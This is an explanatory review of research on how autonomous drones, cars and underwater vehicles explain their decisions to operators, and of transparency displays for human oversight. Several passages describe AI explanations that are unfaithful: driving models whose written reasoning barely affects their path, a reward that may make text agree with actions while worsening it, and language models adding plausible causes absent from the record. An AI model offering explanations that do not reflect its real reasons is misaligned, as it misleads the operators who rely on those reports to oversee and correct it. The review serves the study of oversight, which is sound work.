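*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify which parts of a scene matter. At a junction, for example, a green light may be letting the car proceed, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked van may be irrelevant. The researchers put 7,285 questions of this kind to 13 models and found almost no relationship between how well a model answered and how well it predicted a driver's path. The model that predicted paths most accurately came seventh on the questions.

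This shows that good answers don't predict good driving, but comparing models cannot show whether the text influences the path that any one of them plans. Chembu and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment, using a scene in which a car accelerates through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives, including an emergency stop for a red light and turns to the left and right. Alpamayo-1.5 planned nearly the same path every time. Another driving model, OpenREAD, did the same when it could see the images, but the text began to affect its path when the researchers hid them.

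Chembu and colleagues call the reasoning "ornamental", which is too strong a conclusion from one scene. Their result conflicts with that of Manalu and colleagues, who ran 349 driving events three times each and found that Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to changed text on average. Clear images of an open junction might have outweighed the text in Chembu and colleagues' scene, but the model also ignored the text when they hid the images. Resolving the conflict will require testing the same edits on many more scenes.

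Chembu and colleagues also suggest that NVIDIA's agreement reward may have done some harm. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% of their questions correctly, fewer than the 46% expected from guessing, while a general model from the family it was built on answered 71% correctly. The reward penalises any explanation that does not fit the planned path, and they suspect that this discouraged correct reasoning about unusual situations. If so, a designer can make the text agree with the driving while making the text worse. This remains a hypothesis, because they compared only three reward designs and did not retrain any model.

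Song and colleagues, as summarised by Manalu and colleagues, trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could remain good without it. They proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to drive without giving reasons, but a model that has learned to give reasons may still use them.

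The methods for these tests come from research on general language models, which don't control vehicles. Some studies edit a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes, while others alter a cue in the question and check whether the explanation reflects it. Manalu and colleagues also cite warnings from that field against treating a single test as conclusive. An explanation may omit an influential factor because it is short, and a 40-token explanation of a driving decision has to omit nearly all of them.

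### Sentences and rule traces

The record from a drone that runs Soar is tedious to read, but it contains the steps that led from the detector's output to the decision. Anyone with the software can check those steps by deleting an entry from working memory and rerunning the decision.

Anyone can read a sentence written by a learned model, and it may mention things for which no programmer wrote a symbol, such as a pedestrian who seems about to step back onto the kerb. But the software does not guarantee that the sentence affected the decision. Researchers have to show by experiment that it did, and the experiments described here all used cars. The same edits would work on a search drone. If the drone writes that it has seen a person by the trees and is moving closer, a tester could change "a person" to "a ball" and see whether it still moves closer.

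How much a model's sentences affect its driving may change from one version to the next. Manalu and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture as the form of Alpamayo-R1 they tested, and differs only in having also been trained with reinforcement learning. Pasting in a decision from another scene moved the older model's path by 0.07 metres and the newer one's by 0.48 metres. Operators who had learned how much the older model's sentences mattered would have to learn this again after the update, even though the sentences on the screen might look the same.

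## How an explanation is built from the software's own state

When a drone makes decisions by following written rules, the easiest explanation to produce is a list of the rules it applied. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) observes that such lists tend to make poor explanations because they include too much detail about how the program works and leave out why its designers built it that way.

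Suppose the search drone leaves its route to inspect an object. The list might show, among many other steps, that the software ranked inspection above continuing the search because the battery was well charged. It would not show that the charge matters because a detour uses power the drone needs to get home. The designer had that reason in mind when writing the rule but never put it in the software.

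The list also grows quickly. In a typical mission, TacAir-Soar, the simulated fighter pilot, fires rules more than 6,000 times. Reading the list at one entry per second would take more than 100 minutes.

### Rerunning the decision

Johnson wrote a program called Debrief to explain TacAir-Soar's decisions without such a list. Debrief treats a fact as a reason for a decision if the decision would have been different without it, and it finds these facts by experiment:

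1. During the flight, Debrief stores each decision that developers have marked as explainable, along with everything in working memory that has changed since the last one.
2. When a user asks about a decision, Debrief rebuilds working memory as it stood at that moment.
3. It copies this state into a simulation with no connection to the aircraft's sensors or controls, runs TacAir-Soar's rules on it, and checks that they produce the same decision.
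4. It removes one entry and runs the rules again. If the decision changes, the entry was a reason.
5. If that entry is an object with properties of its own, such as an enemy aircraft, Debrief tests the properties in the same way.
6. It reports the reasons it has found, and what the agent would have done otherwise.

In Johnson's example, a fighter on patrol picked up an unknown aircraft on radar. After a surveillance plane confirmed it was hostile, the fighter closed in and destroyed it with a missile. The user then selected "I started using my weapons" from a summary of the mission and asked why. Debrief needed seven reruns to answer: two to establish that the other aircraft mattered, and five to identify which of its properties did. The reasons included that the fighter had chosen its path of approach and that the rules of engagement, which set the conditions for an attack, allowed it to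 fire. Debrief also reported that the fighter might otherwise have flown closer.

The user can then ask about one of the reasons. When asked why the rules of engagement allowed an attack, Debrief answered that the aircraft was known to be hostile, the fighter had identified it electronically, and the surveillance plane had confirmed this.

Seven reruns are enough because Soar's chunking turns each result into a rule. When Debrief removes an irrelevant fact, such as the position of a distant aircraft, the learned rule still matches and supplies the answer immediately. Debrief has to rerun the simulation only when removing a fact stops the rule from matching, and that fact is nearly always relevant.

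Debrief also uses learned rules to store the states it will need later. A typical mission produces several hundred stored states, which Johnson considers more efficient than recording over 6,000 rule firings. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since one stored state may take up more memory than the record of one firing. The user benefits more from having less to read, because the answer gives a few facts about the situation and omits the rules.

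There is good reason to think these explanations are faithful, because Debrief changes the facts and observes whether the decision changes. Manalu and colleagues did much the same when they erased objects from a car's camera images to see whether its path changed. But Debrief tests the rules the agent has when the user asks the question. If the agent has learned new rules since the flight, the check in step 3 would detect a decision that differs from the original, but not the same decision made for different reasons.

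US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried Debrief during its development. Johnson reports that they found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour, and that the explanations built confidence in the agent. The pilots often wanted to challenge statements in an explanation, so he added questions about the agent's beliefs. He gives no figures and no comparison with pilots who had no explanations, and the trials did not establish whether Debrief helped pilots spot the agent's mistakes.

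### When removing one fact changes nothing

Debrief can miss the reasons for a decision when more than one was sufficient on its own. Suppose the search drone flies home if its battery is low or the wind is too strong, and both happen at once. If Debrief removes either fact from the stored state, the drone still flies home because of the other. Since neither removal changes the decision, Debrief would report neither fact.

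An operator given no reason might conclude that the drone was faulty. Naming only the battery would be little better, because the operator might replace it and expect the drone to resume the search.

Removing facts in pairs would solve this case. With both facts removed, the drone keeps searching, and restoring either one sends it home, so each is sufficient on its own. But the number of tests rises quickly. A state with 20 entries has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three.

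The list of fired rules avoids this weakness because Soar would fire both the battery rule and the wind rule. So a better explainer might use the list to decide which facts to remove together, but still report only the facts.

Johnson acknowledges that Debrief can also fail to detect that a decision depended on something being absent. Suppose a rule allows the drone to climb if it has no report of a helicopter nearby. The lack of a report is one of the reasons for climbing, but working memory contains no entry for Debrief to remove. Developers can work around this by storing an explicit value, such as "helicopter: unknown", but only for absences they expect to matter.

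ACT-R would add another difficulty because its recall includes random noise. In the earlier example, the drone had a 64% chance of recalling that a barn was empty, so more than a third of the reruns would end differently even if the explainer removed nothing. To find a reason, the explainer would have to run each version of the situation many times and compare how often the drone searched the barn again.

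### An explainer outside the agent

Debrief runs inside the agent it explains. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006), in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, accept that this design gives Debrief direct access to the agent's reasoning, but object that it ties Debrief to one kind of agent and hinders the agent's performance. They extended VISTA, a toolkit for displaying what an agent is doing, with a separate explaining agent. The performing agent flies the aircraft as usual, and the explaining agent reconstructs the reasons for its behaviour from a record of that behaviour, without direct access to its decisions.

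Developers give the explaining agent general facts about air combat and a description of the performing agent's design, including its goals and the conditions for pursuing each one. A user can click on a goal to see its purpose, which conditions led the performing agent to pursue it, what else that agent could be doing, and why it is not doing that. The explaining agent can therefore supply some of the designers' reasons that a list of rules leaves out.

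Taylor and colleagues chose seven types of question, based on earlier research into what people ask when they want information. A search drone's operator might ask all of them:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause | Why did the drone leave its route? |
| Purpose | What is the inspection for? |
| Enablement | How was the drone able to get a close photograph? |
| Expectation | Why didn't the drone alert the ground team? |
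| Missing detail | Where is the object? |
| Quantity | How many objects has the drone inspected? |
| Property | What is the camera's range? |

*Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a guide on the GOAL agent-programming language's website, says that only the first four types ask for an explanation of behaviour. The other three ask for facts that an ordinary display could show. The guide also warns that an explainer outside the agent may duplicate much of what the agent contains.

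Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) note in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* that explanations programmers write by hand may become inaccurate when someone changes the program without updating them. For example, if a developer lowered the search drone's return threshold from 30% to 20% battery but forgot to change the explainer's description, the operator would expect the drone home too early. Debrief would avoid this problem because it runs the rules themselves.

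Taylor and colleagues tested VISTA with six software testers and six engineers who had built such agents. They read a description of how a fighter should intercept an enemy, then watched recordings of TacAir-Soar doing it. In one recording it flew correctly, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in a third it started the interception too early. Half the participants had the full display with explanations, and the other half had a reduced display with the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading, weapons and route.

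Most participants did well when a mistake was visible in the aircraft's behaviour. Those with the full display described the agent's reasoning better, were more accurate about times and distances, and were more consistent from one recording to the next. The explanations seem most useful when the agent does the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reason, because an observer may have no other way to notice. For example, a drone might correctly return home because it has misread its battery, and the operator would want to know about the error before the next flight.

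Only three people of each kind used each display, so the study cannot show how large the benefit is. The full display also added the enemy's range and bearing and a list of mission milestones, which alone could account for the better answers about times and distances. The participants were checking recordings against a written standard, whereas an operator has to judge the vehicle during the mission, often without such a standard.

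### Reasons that the program does not contain

Neither Debrief nor VISTA can recover a reason that a program never stored in any form. Core and colleagues give the example of a simulated team of soldiers who throw a grenade into a room before entering. If the program stores this as a fixed sequence of steps, it has no record of why the soldiers throw the grenade, so an explainer can report only that they throw it before they enter.

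van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, had this problem with *Full Spectrum Command*, a US Army training game. The game logged thousands or tens of thousands of events in each mission. Afterwards, the player could click on a simulated soldier and ask about his platoon's task, progress, casualties and ammunition. The explainer looked up the answers in the log and did not rerun any decisions. It could report that one squad was securing the perimeter of a building while another waited to attack, but not why the perimeter had to come first.

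The developers removed the explanations for smaller units, partly because these revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. This made sense for a training game, whose players were meant to concentrate on their platoons. On a real vehicle, it would hide behaviour that the operator needs to see. When an explanation exposes a flaw, the developers should correct the flaw and keep the explanation.

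Core and colleagues describe how much work it takes to build an explainer for different kinds of program. If the program represents its goals, and the conditions and effects of its actions, developers can import them automatically. If it consists of rules, someone usually has to annotate them, because a rule's conditions may mix real requirements with reasons to abort and internal bookkeeping. A drone running Soar would need this annotation, even though anyone can read its rules. If the program is a fixed procedure, an expert has to write all the reasons by hand.

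### Explaining by beliefs and goals

Belief-desire-intention agents store some of the reasons for their actions in a form that people already use to explain actions. According to *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, research by the psychologist Bertram Malle found that about 80% of people's explanations of intentional actions gave the actor's reasons. These are beliefs, desires and "valuings", Malle's term for judgements that something is good or preferable. The rest described the background to those reasons or whatever made the action possible, such as skill.

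Suppose the search drone descends to 20 metres. In its plan, the descent is a step toward identifying an object, which is a step toward finding the missing person. An explainer could give the immediate goal (identifying the object), the higher goal (finding the person), the belief that triggered the plan (that the object is unverified), or the next step (taking a close photograph). All four are true and present in the program. The difficulty is choosing among them, because an operator does not want the whole plan every time the drone changes altitude.

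What an explanation should include depends on what the operator already knows. An operator who has just seen the detection doesn't need to be told about it, and might want to know what the drone will do next. Another who has just switched from a different drone might need to be told about the detection first. To choose what to include, the software needs a record of what it has displayed and an estimate of what the operator has noticed.

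In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer compared four methods of selecting beliefs and goals for an explanation. They asked 20 trainees which explanations of a simulated character's behaviour they found most useful, and used the answers to recommend different types of explanation for different conditions. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues note in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* that an explanation drawn directly from the agent's reasoning needs no additional information, but its quality is uncertain.

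Including valuings may improve an explanation. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a survey in which participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included them. The survey also found evidence that explanations with a single factor were too short. For the descending drone, a fuller explanation might be that the object is unverified and that the software ranks a close photograph above covering more ground.

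But a designer should add a valuing to an explanation only if the agent has one. Some agents choose between plans by comparing their costs or risks, and an explainer can truthfully report that comparison. Others try plans in the order a programmer listed them. Explaining such a choice as a preference for the safer route would please the survey participants but mislead the operator, who might then expect the drone to choose the safer route elsewhere.

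Preference surveys cannot detect this problem because participants see the explanation but not the program. Changing the stored value and rerunning the agent would detect it. Debrief runs a version of this test for each answer. An explainer that reads reasons off a plan does not run the test, although a well-designed agent should pass it.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) extends the questions such agents can answer to include why they did one thing instead of another. This suits supervisors, who usually ask for an explanation because they expected something else. If the operator asks why the drone descended instead of continuing its search, the explainer can leave out every reason the two actions share, such as the goal of finding the person.

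### Questions to an underwater vehicle

An underwater vehicle's behaviour is hard to explain because the operator cannot see the vehicle and sound carries little data through water. A group at Heriot-Watt University and the company SeeByte developed MIRIAM, a chat interface that runs beside SeeByte's map display. *MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes how an operator can ask about a vehicle's plan, objectives, past activities and progress. The interface also sends unprompted messages, such as fault warnings.

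During sea trials in 2018, the group combined MIRIAM with a surface vehicle that received acoustic signals from the underwater vehicles and passed them on by radio. According to *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), this extended the distance over which an operator could monitor and control the underwater vehicles. Information may still arrive late or incomplete, so the interface sometimes has to explain a manoeuvre before it has enough data to establish the reason.

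MIRIAM takes its reasons from an expert's account of the vehicle's behaviour, not from the vehicle's program. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) had an expert watch recorded missions and say aloud why the vehicle was behaving as it did, then turned the comments into a tree of possible reasons for each behaviour. When an operator asks a question, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission data it has received and gives each possible reason a confidence level of high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%).

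For example, the operator sees the vehicle spiralling upward and asks why. MIRIAM may answer that the vehicle is either getting a GPS position before starting a survey or moving to a safe depth, each with medium confidence. When the operator asks again after the survey begins, MIRIAM answers with high confidence that the vehicle was getting a position. MIRIAM builds its answers from sentence templates because customers such as the military prefer wording that does not vary.

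The method works for any kind of software, including neural networks, because the expert only needs to see the vehicle's behaviour. Relying on behaviour alone is also its main weakness, because the tree has no branch for a software fault that the expert never encountered. If such a fault makes the vehicle surface, MIRIAM will look for the best match among ordinary reasons. NVIDIA's written reasons for driving decisions also came from observers, who watched recordings. MIRIAM at least shows the operator that there is more than one candidate reason.

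Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested three styles of explanation with 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, seven for each style. Participants watched three recorded missions with a chat beside the map, then rated the explanations from 1 to 7. The last two columns show how strongly participants agreed, on average, that the explanations had increased their understanding.

| Style | Trust | Satisfaction | How the vehicles work | What they were doing |
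|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, in detail | 77% | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| One reason, in detail | 68% | 5.5 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Several reasons, briefly | 72% | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

The brief list of several reasons got the highest ratings for understanding, and no other differences were statistically significant. The researchers recommend this style. The result fits Winikoff and Sidorenko's finding that an explanation with a single factor is too short. The single-reason style also has a practical drawback, because MIRIAM gives only the reason with the highest confidence, and in one mission the most likely reason changed as more data arrived. Participants who had seen only the first reason then had to replace it with another.

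The evidence is limited. Participants rated how much they had learned, but nobody tested whether they could predict what the vehicle would do next. They were experts who rated their existing knowledge at more than 6 out of 7, so the result may not hold for new operators, who might need the details the brief style leaves out. Each average combines ratings from three missions by the same seven people, so the significance tests may overstate the strength of the evidence.

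A separate study, *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018), found that adding the chat to the map could help operators of simulated missions maintain situation awareness, whatever their cognitive style. MIRIAM also reports progress and faults and sets reminders, so the explanations may have contributed only part of the benefit.

### What the drone had recorded and what people learned later

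SoarTech, where Taylor and colleagues developed VISTA, later won a US Air Force contract for EpEx, a system for explaining the behavior of drones, or unmanned aerial systems (UAS). The name is short for Episodic Memory Reconstruction for UAS Behavior Explanation. According to the company, the main challenge is that an operator reviewing a mission has different information from what the drone had when it made a decision.

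Suppose the search drone follows an object for ten minutes, and a ground team then discovers that it is a ball. The decision looks foolish to the operator at the review, but when the drone made it, working memory contained a person detected with high confidence at a plausible distance from the victim's last known position. An explanation has to restore that earlier state, as Debrief does. It should also show how the state differed from the facts, because the operator otherwise can't tell whether the mistake came from the detector or from the rules that acted on its output.

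SoarTech's *EpEx* combines a drone's internal records with outside observations to find the decisions that mattered most. SoarTech now offers it as a general engine for diagnosis and explanation, and lists debriefing autonomous missions among its uses. The company claims that EpEx's causal models need little or no training data, but its product description includes no results from tests with operators.

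Explanations are harder to reconstruct from planning software. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* uses the example of a car that has stopped behind a truck for a long time. A passenger may wonder whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass it, or having a technical problem. The planner may have compared many possible futures with uncertain outcomes, so the answer may not be stored as an entry in memory. Removing the truck from the stored state would confirm that it was a reason for stopping, but would not show whether the car was waiting for the truck to move or waiting to pass it. To find that out, an explainer could change the forecast, for example by clearing the oncoming lane, and see whether the planned path changes.

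The Heriot-Watt thesis *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* instead uses a simplified model to represent the vehicle's software. Such a model learns to reproduce the vehicle's choices with a structure that people can follow, such as a short decision tree. It can help people predict what the vehicle will do, but it can also reproduce the vehicle's choices using different factors. If the search drone has always met strong wind and low batteries together, a tree that mentions only the battery will match every recorded return, but it will fail to predict the drone's return on the first windy flight with a full battery.

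The thesis also compares templates and language models as ways to put an explanation into words. Templates limit the operator to answers that someone prepared. A language model can handle more varied questions, but it may add a plausible cause that isn't in the drone's record. Developers could reduce this risk by letting the model phrase only reasons that a rerun has confirmed.

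## Showing the vehicle's reasoning during a mission

Debrief explains a decision when someone asks about it. During a mission, the operator may not know to ask, for instance because a drone changed its route while the operator was watching another one. Some displays therefore show part of the software's reasoning before anyone asks, and their designers have to decide how much of it an operator can use. US Army researchers have proposed a model for making that decision, and several experiments have tested displays that follow it.

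### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents the SAT model, which sorts what an interface can show about a vehicle's software into three levels. Level 1 covers the vehicle's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasons for those actions, including the constraints the software took into account. Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the forecast.

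Suppose the search drone is flying to a lake at 10 metres per second. Its software switches from the direct route through a valley to one along a ridge, which adds 600 metres.

| Level | What the display might show |
|---|---|
| 1 | Flying to the lake. New route along the ridge. Battery 62%. |
| 2 | The radio link is weak in the valley. The ridge route keeps the link but is 600 metres longer. |
| 3 | Arrival at 14:32, one minute later than planned. Battery on arrival 48% to 54%. The wind report is three hours old. |

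With level 1 alone, the operator knows that the drone has turned. Level 2 helps when the operator has information the drone lacks. If a ground team has just set up a radio relay in the valley, the operator can see that the reason for the detour no longer holds and send the drone back to the direct route. Level 3 can show that a sensible decision may cause a problem later. If the drone needs 50% of its battery to search the lake and fly home, the detour may leave it with too little when it reaches the lake.

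The SAT model's levels resemble Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they describe what the interface shows rather than what the operator knows. A designer can also leave one out, whereas each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome.

The model also draws on the belief-desire-intention framework, and an agent built on that framework already stores much of what the first two levels require. Its goals and current plan belong to level 1, and the beliefs that led to the plan belong to level 2. Level 3 requires predictions, which the early Munich ACU did not make, so it could have supplied only the first two levels.

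The model does not guarantee that the information is true. A learned driving model could fill level 2 with a written reason that had no effect on its path, and the display would look the same as one with a faithful explanation.

### Drawing reasons and forecasts

A map makes some reasons obvious. If a planned route bends around a red circle that marks a threat, the operator can see why. Kilgore and Voshell (2014), in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, give an example of a choice the map doesn't explain. A planner sends a distant vehicle to a target although others are much closer. It may have chosen that vehicle for its speed or its sensors, neither of which appears on the map. On a conventional display, the operator has to click on each vehicle, read its details and remember them while checking the next.

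Kilgore and Voshell use ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen developed, to show the reasons in the vehicles' icons. An icon is larger when its vehicle can reach the target sooner, and looks more solid when the vehicle's sensors suit the task better. This lets the operator compare all the vehicles at a glance.

The icons show the same two factors whatever factors the planner used. If it chose the distant vehicle because the others were low on fuel, and that vehicle was also fast and well equipped, the display would suggest the wrong reason. The operator might then expect the planner to send the same vehicle next time, even if the others had refuelled. For the display to show the real reason, designers would have to derive the icons from the factors in the planner's calculation.

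Forecasts raise a different problem, because people often misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, while the same change in odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks about fivefold. They found no agreement in earlier research on the best way to show uncertainty, but they suggest using ranges and graphics instead of bare numbers, and training people to read them. In one air traffic control experiment they review, a graphic showing the margin of uncertainty worked better than a single probability, but adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

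They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, since people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. But an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure are the same forecast, so a designer who picks one wording knowing that it changes the operator's decision is partly making that decision.

### Watching a ground vehicle

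Boyce, Chen and colleagues tested the model with a simulated ground vehicle that accompanies soldiers on foot (*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, 2015). Three groups of 15 students watched the vehicle's icon move across a map and answered questions about it.

The first group saw four status icons, for perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, which turned green, yellow or red. The second group also saw coloured zones where conditions would help or hinder the vehicle, such as rough ground or radio jamming. The third group saw all this and a forecast of the vehicle's resources at the end of its route, and the opacity of each zone showed whether the information about it was certain.

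| Average result | Status | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four questions about status | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| "How many hazard zones are currently visible?" | 60.8% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Trust before and after (11 to 77) | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

The groups differed significantly on the four status questions taken together (p = 0.014), and about 37% of the variation in scores was associated with the display (η² = 0.37). This doesn't indicate a large benefit, because the groups' average scores were almost the same. They differed mainly in which questions they did well on. The first group was best at naming the resources that were currently green, and the second was best at naming those that had last dropped. Boyce and colleagues found no significant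 differences between the groups on individual questions.

The second and third groups counted hazard zones much better than the first, but only because the first group's displays did not show the zones. Adding forecasts and uncertainty made no significant difference to situation awareness between the second and third groups.

The questions may have been unable to detect a benefit from forecasts, because all eight were about the present or the past, such as which hazard the vehicle had last passed through or why a resource had dropped. The third group's additional icons were meant to show what would happen next.

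Trust rose slightly in the second group and fell slightly in the other two. This difference was significant on one of the questionnaires that Boyce and colleagues gave before and after the session (p = 0.045, η² = 0.137), but not on another. Neither workload nor usability differed significantly. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects, and Boyce and colleagues say it is better regarded as a pilot study.

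Participants' answers about which parts of the display were useful showed a clearer pattern. In the second group, 11 participants named the zones. In the third, which saw the same zones, only three named them and 12 named the status icons. Nobody named the forecast. The additional information may have led people to ignore the reasons that the second group had found useful, as well as the forecasts. Boyce and colleagues mention similar results from a route-planning experiment in their laboratory, where people given a lot of information relied on basic information.

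Barnes and colleagues summarise a follow-up experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, also with the squad robot. This time, situation awareness and trust improved when the display included predictions, but information about uncertainty added no further benefit. So operators can use predictions in this kind of task, and the first experiment's result may have come from its particular icons or questions.

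Neither result shows that people intervene at the right time. Participants in the first experiment had no way to redirect the vehicle, so they could not act on what they understood.

### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants supervised a mixed team of unmanned vehicles through a simplified version of IMPACT, a US military system for defending a base with vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative, and the participant had to choose between them.

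According to Barnes and colleagues, each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each display. One display showed only level 1, another showed levels 1 and 2, and the third showed all three levels. The agent's preferred plan was right in 63% of the missions and the alternative was right in 37%. Alerts during the missions gave information supporting one plan or the other, so participants had to judge whether the recommendation still made sense.

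This setup separates misuse, which is following the software when it is wrong, from disuse, which is rejecting it when it is right. Both fell when Mercado and colleagues added levels 2 and 3. This suggests that participants were distinguishing good recommendations from bad ones, since a display that only made them more suspicious would have reduced misuse but increased disuse. The additional information did not increase their workload or the time they took to choose. They reported more trust when they could see all three levels.

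This is stronger evidence for transparency than the squad robot experiment, because participants made decisions with a correct answer and each person used all three displays. But if the 37% was spread evenly, each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations per display. The richer displays also contained more information about the plans. For example, if level 3 shows that one boat will arrive after the intruder has left, an operator who then rejects the plan has understood the forecast, but may know no more about how the agent reasons.

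In a second experiment, Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the rest of level 3. Participants saw reasons alone, reasons with predictions, or reasons with predictions and uncertainty information. Barnes and colleagues report that the uncertainty information improved decisions, most clearly when the agent's recommendation was wrong. But this time it did not significantly increase trust, and participants rated the display as less usable. Designers relying on those ratings could have removed information that helped people catch the agent's mistakes.

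It is not known why the squad robot's operators gained nothing from information about uncertainty. One plausible explanation is that such information matters most when a person has to choose. A warning that the wind report is three hours old can change which of two routes an operator picks, but it is of little use to someone who can only watch the drone fly one of them.

### When more reasoning made things worse

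An Army research programme called RoboLeader studies software that supervises several vehicles and reports to one person. In its convoy experiments, participants guided three vehicles through simulated territory while talking to their commander and watching for threats. RoboLeader suggested changes to the route as new events occurred. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* reports that it was 66% reliable. Two of its six suggestions in each scenario were wrong, and the participant had to recognise and reject them.

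In her dissertation, Wright (2016) describes two experiments that varied how much of RoboLeader's reasoning participants could see and examined how the other information available to them affected the results. A map showed icons for possible events along the route, and messages from the commander confirmed whether there was activity in the area. A careful participant could compare these sources with RoboLeader's suggestion.

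Barnes and colleagues report that short written explanations reduced misuse, which in this task means accepting a wrong route. But superfluous information made performance worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), increased effort was accompanied by more complacent behaviour.

People who worked harder also accepted more bad advice, possibly because additional facts can raise questions that the operator cannot answer. "Avoid the bridge, enemy activity reported" gives the operator something to check against the map. If the display adds that the report is four hours old, the operator must also decide whether the enemy has moved on and whether RoboLeader has already accounted for the report's age. With a commander on the radio and threats to watch for, the operator's easiest option is to accept the suggestion.

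An operator may accept a wrong suggestion without checking it, or may check it but misunderstand what the map shows. Counting errors does not reveal which happened. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* describes an experiment that tracked participants' eye movements to distinguish the two. The difference matters to designers because a clearer map would help only operators who look at it.

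### Scripted agents

Most of these experiments tested displays, not the software that would reason on board. Boyce and colleagues' vehicle followed a predefined path through zones that a route planner would take into account, but no planner had used those zones to choose the path. In the convoy and base defence experiments, the researchers fixed how often the agent would be wrong, so its recommendations were effectively scripted too.

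A script helps researchers compare displays because if every participant sees the same mistakes, differences in performance are more likely to come from the display. But a real agent might give a sensible reason that played no part in its choice, or fail in a way that its reasons do not reveal. Scripted experiments cannot measure how operators cope with either problem, because the researchers write the reasons to suit the recommendations.

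The projects behind these experiments did plan to use software that reasons. Chen and colleagues describe a squad robot running Goal Driven Autonomy, a framework that works out a series of states, actions and expected events leading to a goal, and adjusts when something else happens. The framework would pass this information to the part of the system that produces the display. Knowing about a mismatch between expected and actual events would be especially valuable to a soldier, because it would explain why the robot had suddenly abandoned a plan.

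IMPACT has planning software too, but Barnes and colleagues say its processing is opaque to the operator. The interface instead compares the resulting plans by fuel consumption, time to target and similar measures. An operator can choose well from the comparison without knowing how the software produced the plans, so good results with this kind of display are weak evidence that operators can follow an algorithm.

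Barnes and colleagues also describe a simulated robot, built by Wang and colleagues, that generated its own explanations. Its planner estimated the likelihood and value of different outcomes. It also estimated its human partner's preferences and updated those estimates as the partner made decisions. In preliminary results, people who understood the basis of the robot's decisions followed fewer bad ones and were less likely to dismiss a low-ability robot when it was right. This study comes closer to testing a vehicle's reasoning and its display together, but it compares giving explanations with giving none, so it does not show whether another kind of planner with equally good explanations would have done worse.

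### What the reviews find

The wider literature is moderately encouraging. Narrative reviews and meta-analyses, including a 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, link greater transparency to more accurate use of automation and find no increase in decision time or perceived workload. Mercado and colleagues' results fit this pattern.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* provides similar evidence from ships. In this study, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and grounding. The dissertation that includes this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Unlike the students who watched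 the squad robot, these participants knew the job. A navigator may understand at a glance why one ship is giving way to another when a newcomer would be puzzled.

The finding about workload is surprising because Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount operators had to read. A good display may save as much work as it creates, for example when the software calculates the battery level on arrival so the operator doesn't have to. But people can also keep their workload steady by ignoring what they don't need, as Boyce and colleagues' third group apparently did.

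Designers also cannot use pooled results to decide how much to show. Researchers have presented the same three levels as zones on a map, sentences and comparisons of plans, and an average across these combines good displays with poor ones. In the convoy experiments, showing reasons reduced errors up to a point, after which more information increased them. That point will probably differ between a student with one convoy and an experienced navigator on a familiar route.

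### Short deadlines and several vehicles

Most of these experiments gave people time to read. If an operator needs five seconds to read a two-sentence explanation, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time. If an operator has only a few seconds to veto an action, an explanation that takes longer to read is useless for that decision, however accurate it is. For example, an operator can override a fast missile defence system only until a critical moment, after which it acts automatically.

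This is harder with several vehicles. If ten drones each show one explanation a minute, and each explanation takes five seconds to read, the operator spends 50 seconds of every minute reading. Showing the same facts through the size and solidity of icons, as Kilgore and Voshell do, takes less reading. Another option is to display reasons only when a drone departs from its plan, but the software then has to determine which departures the operator would want to know about.

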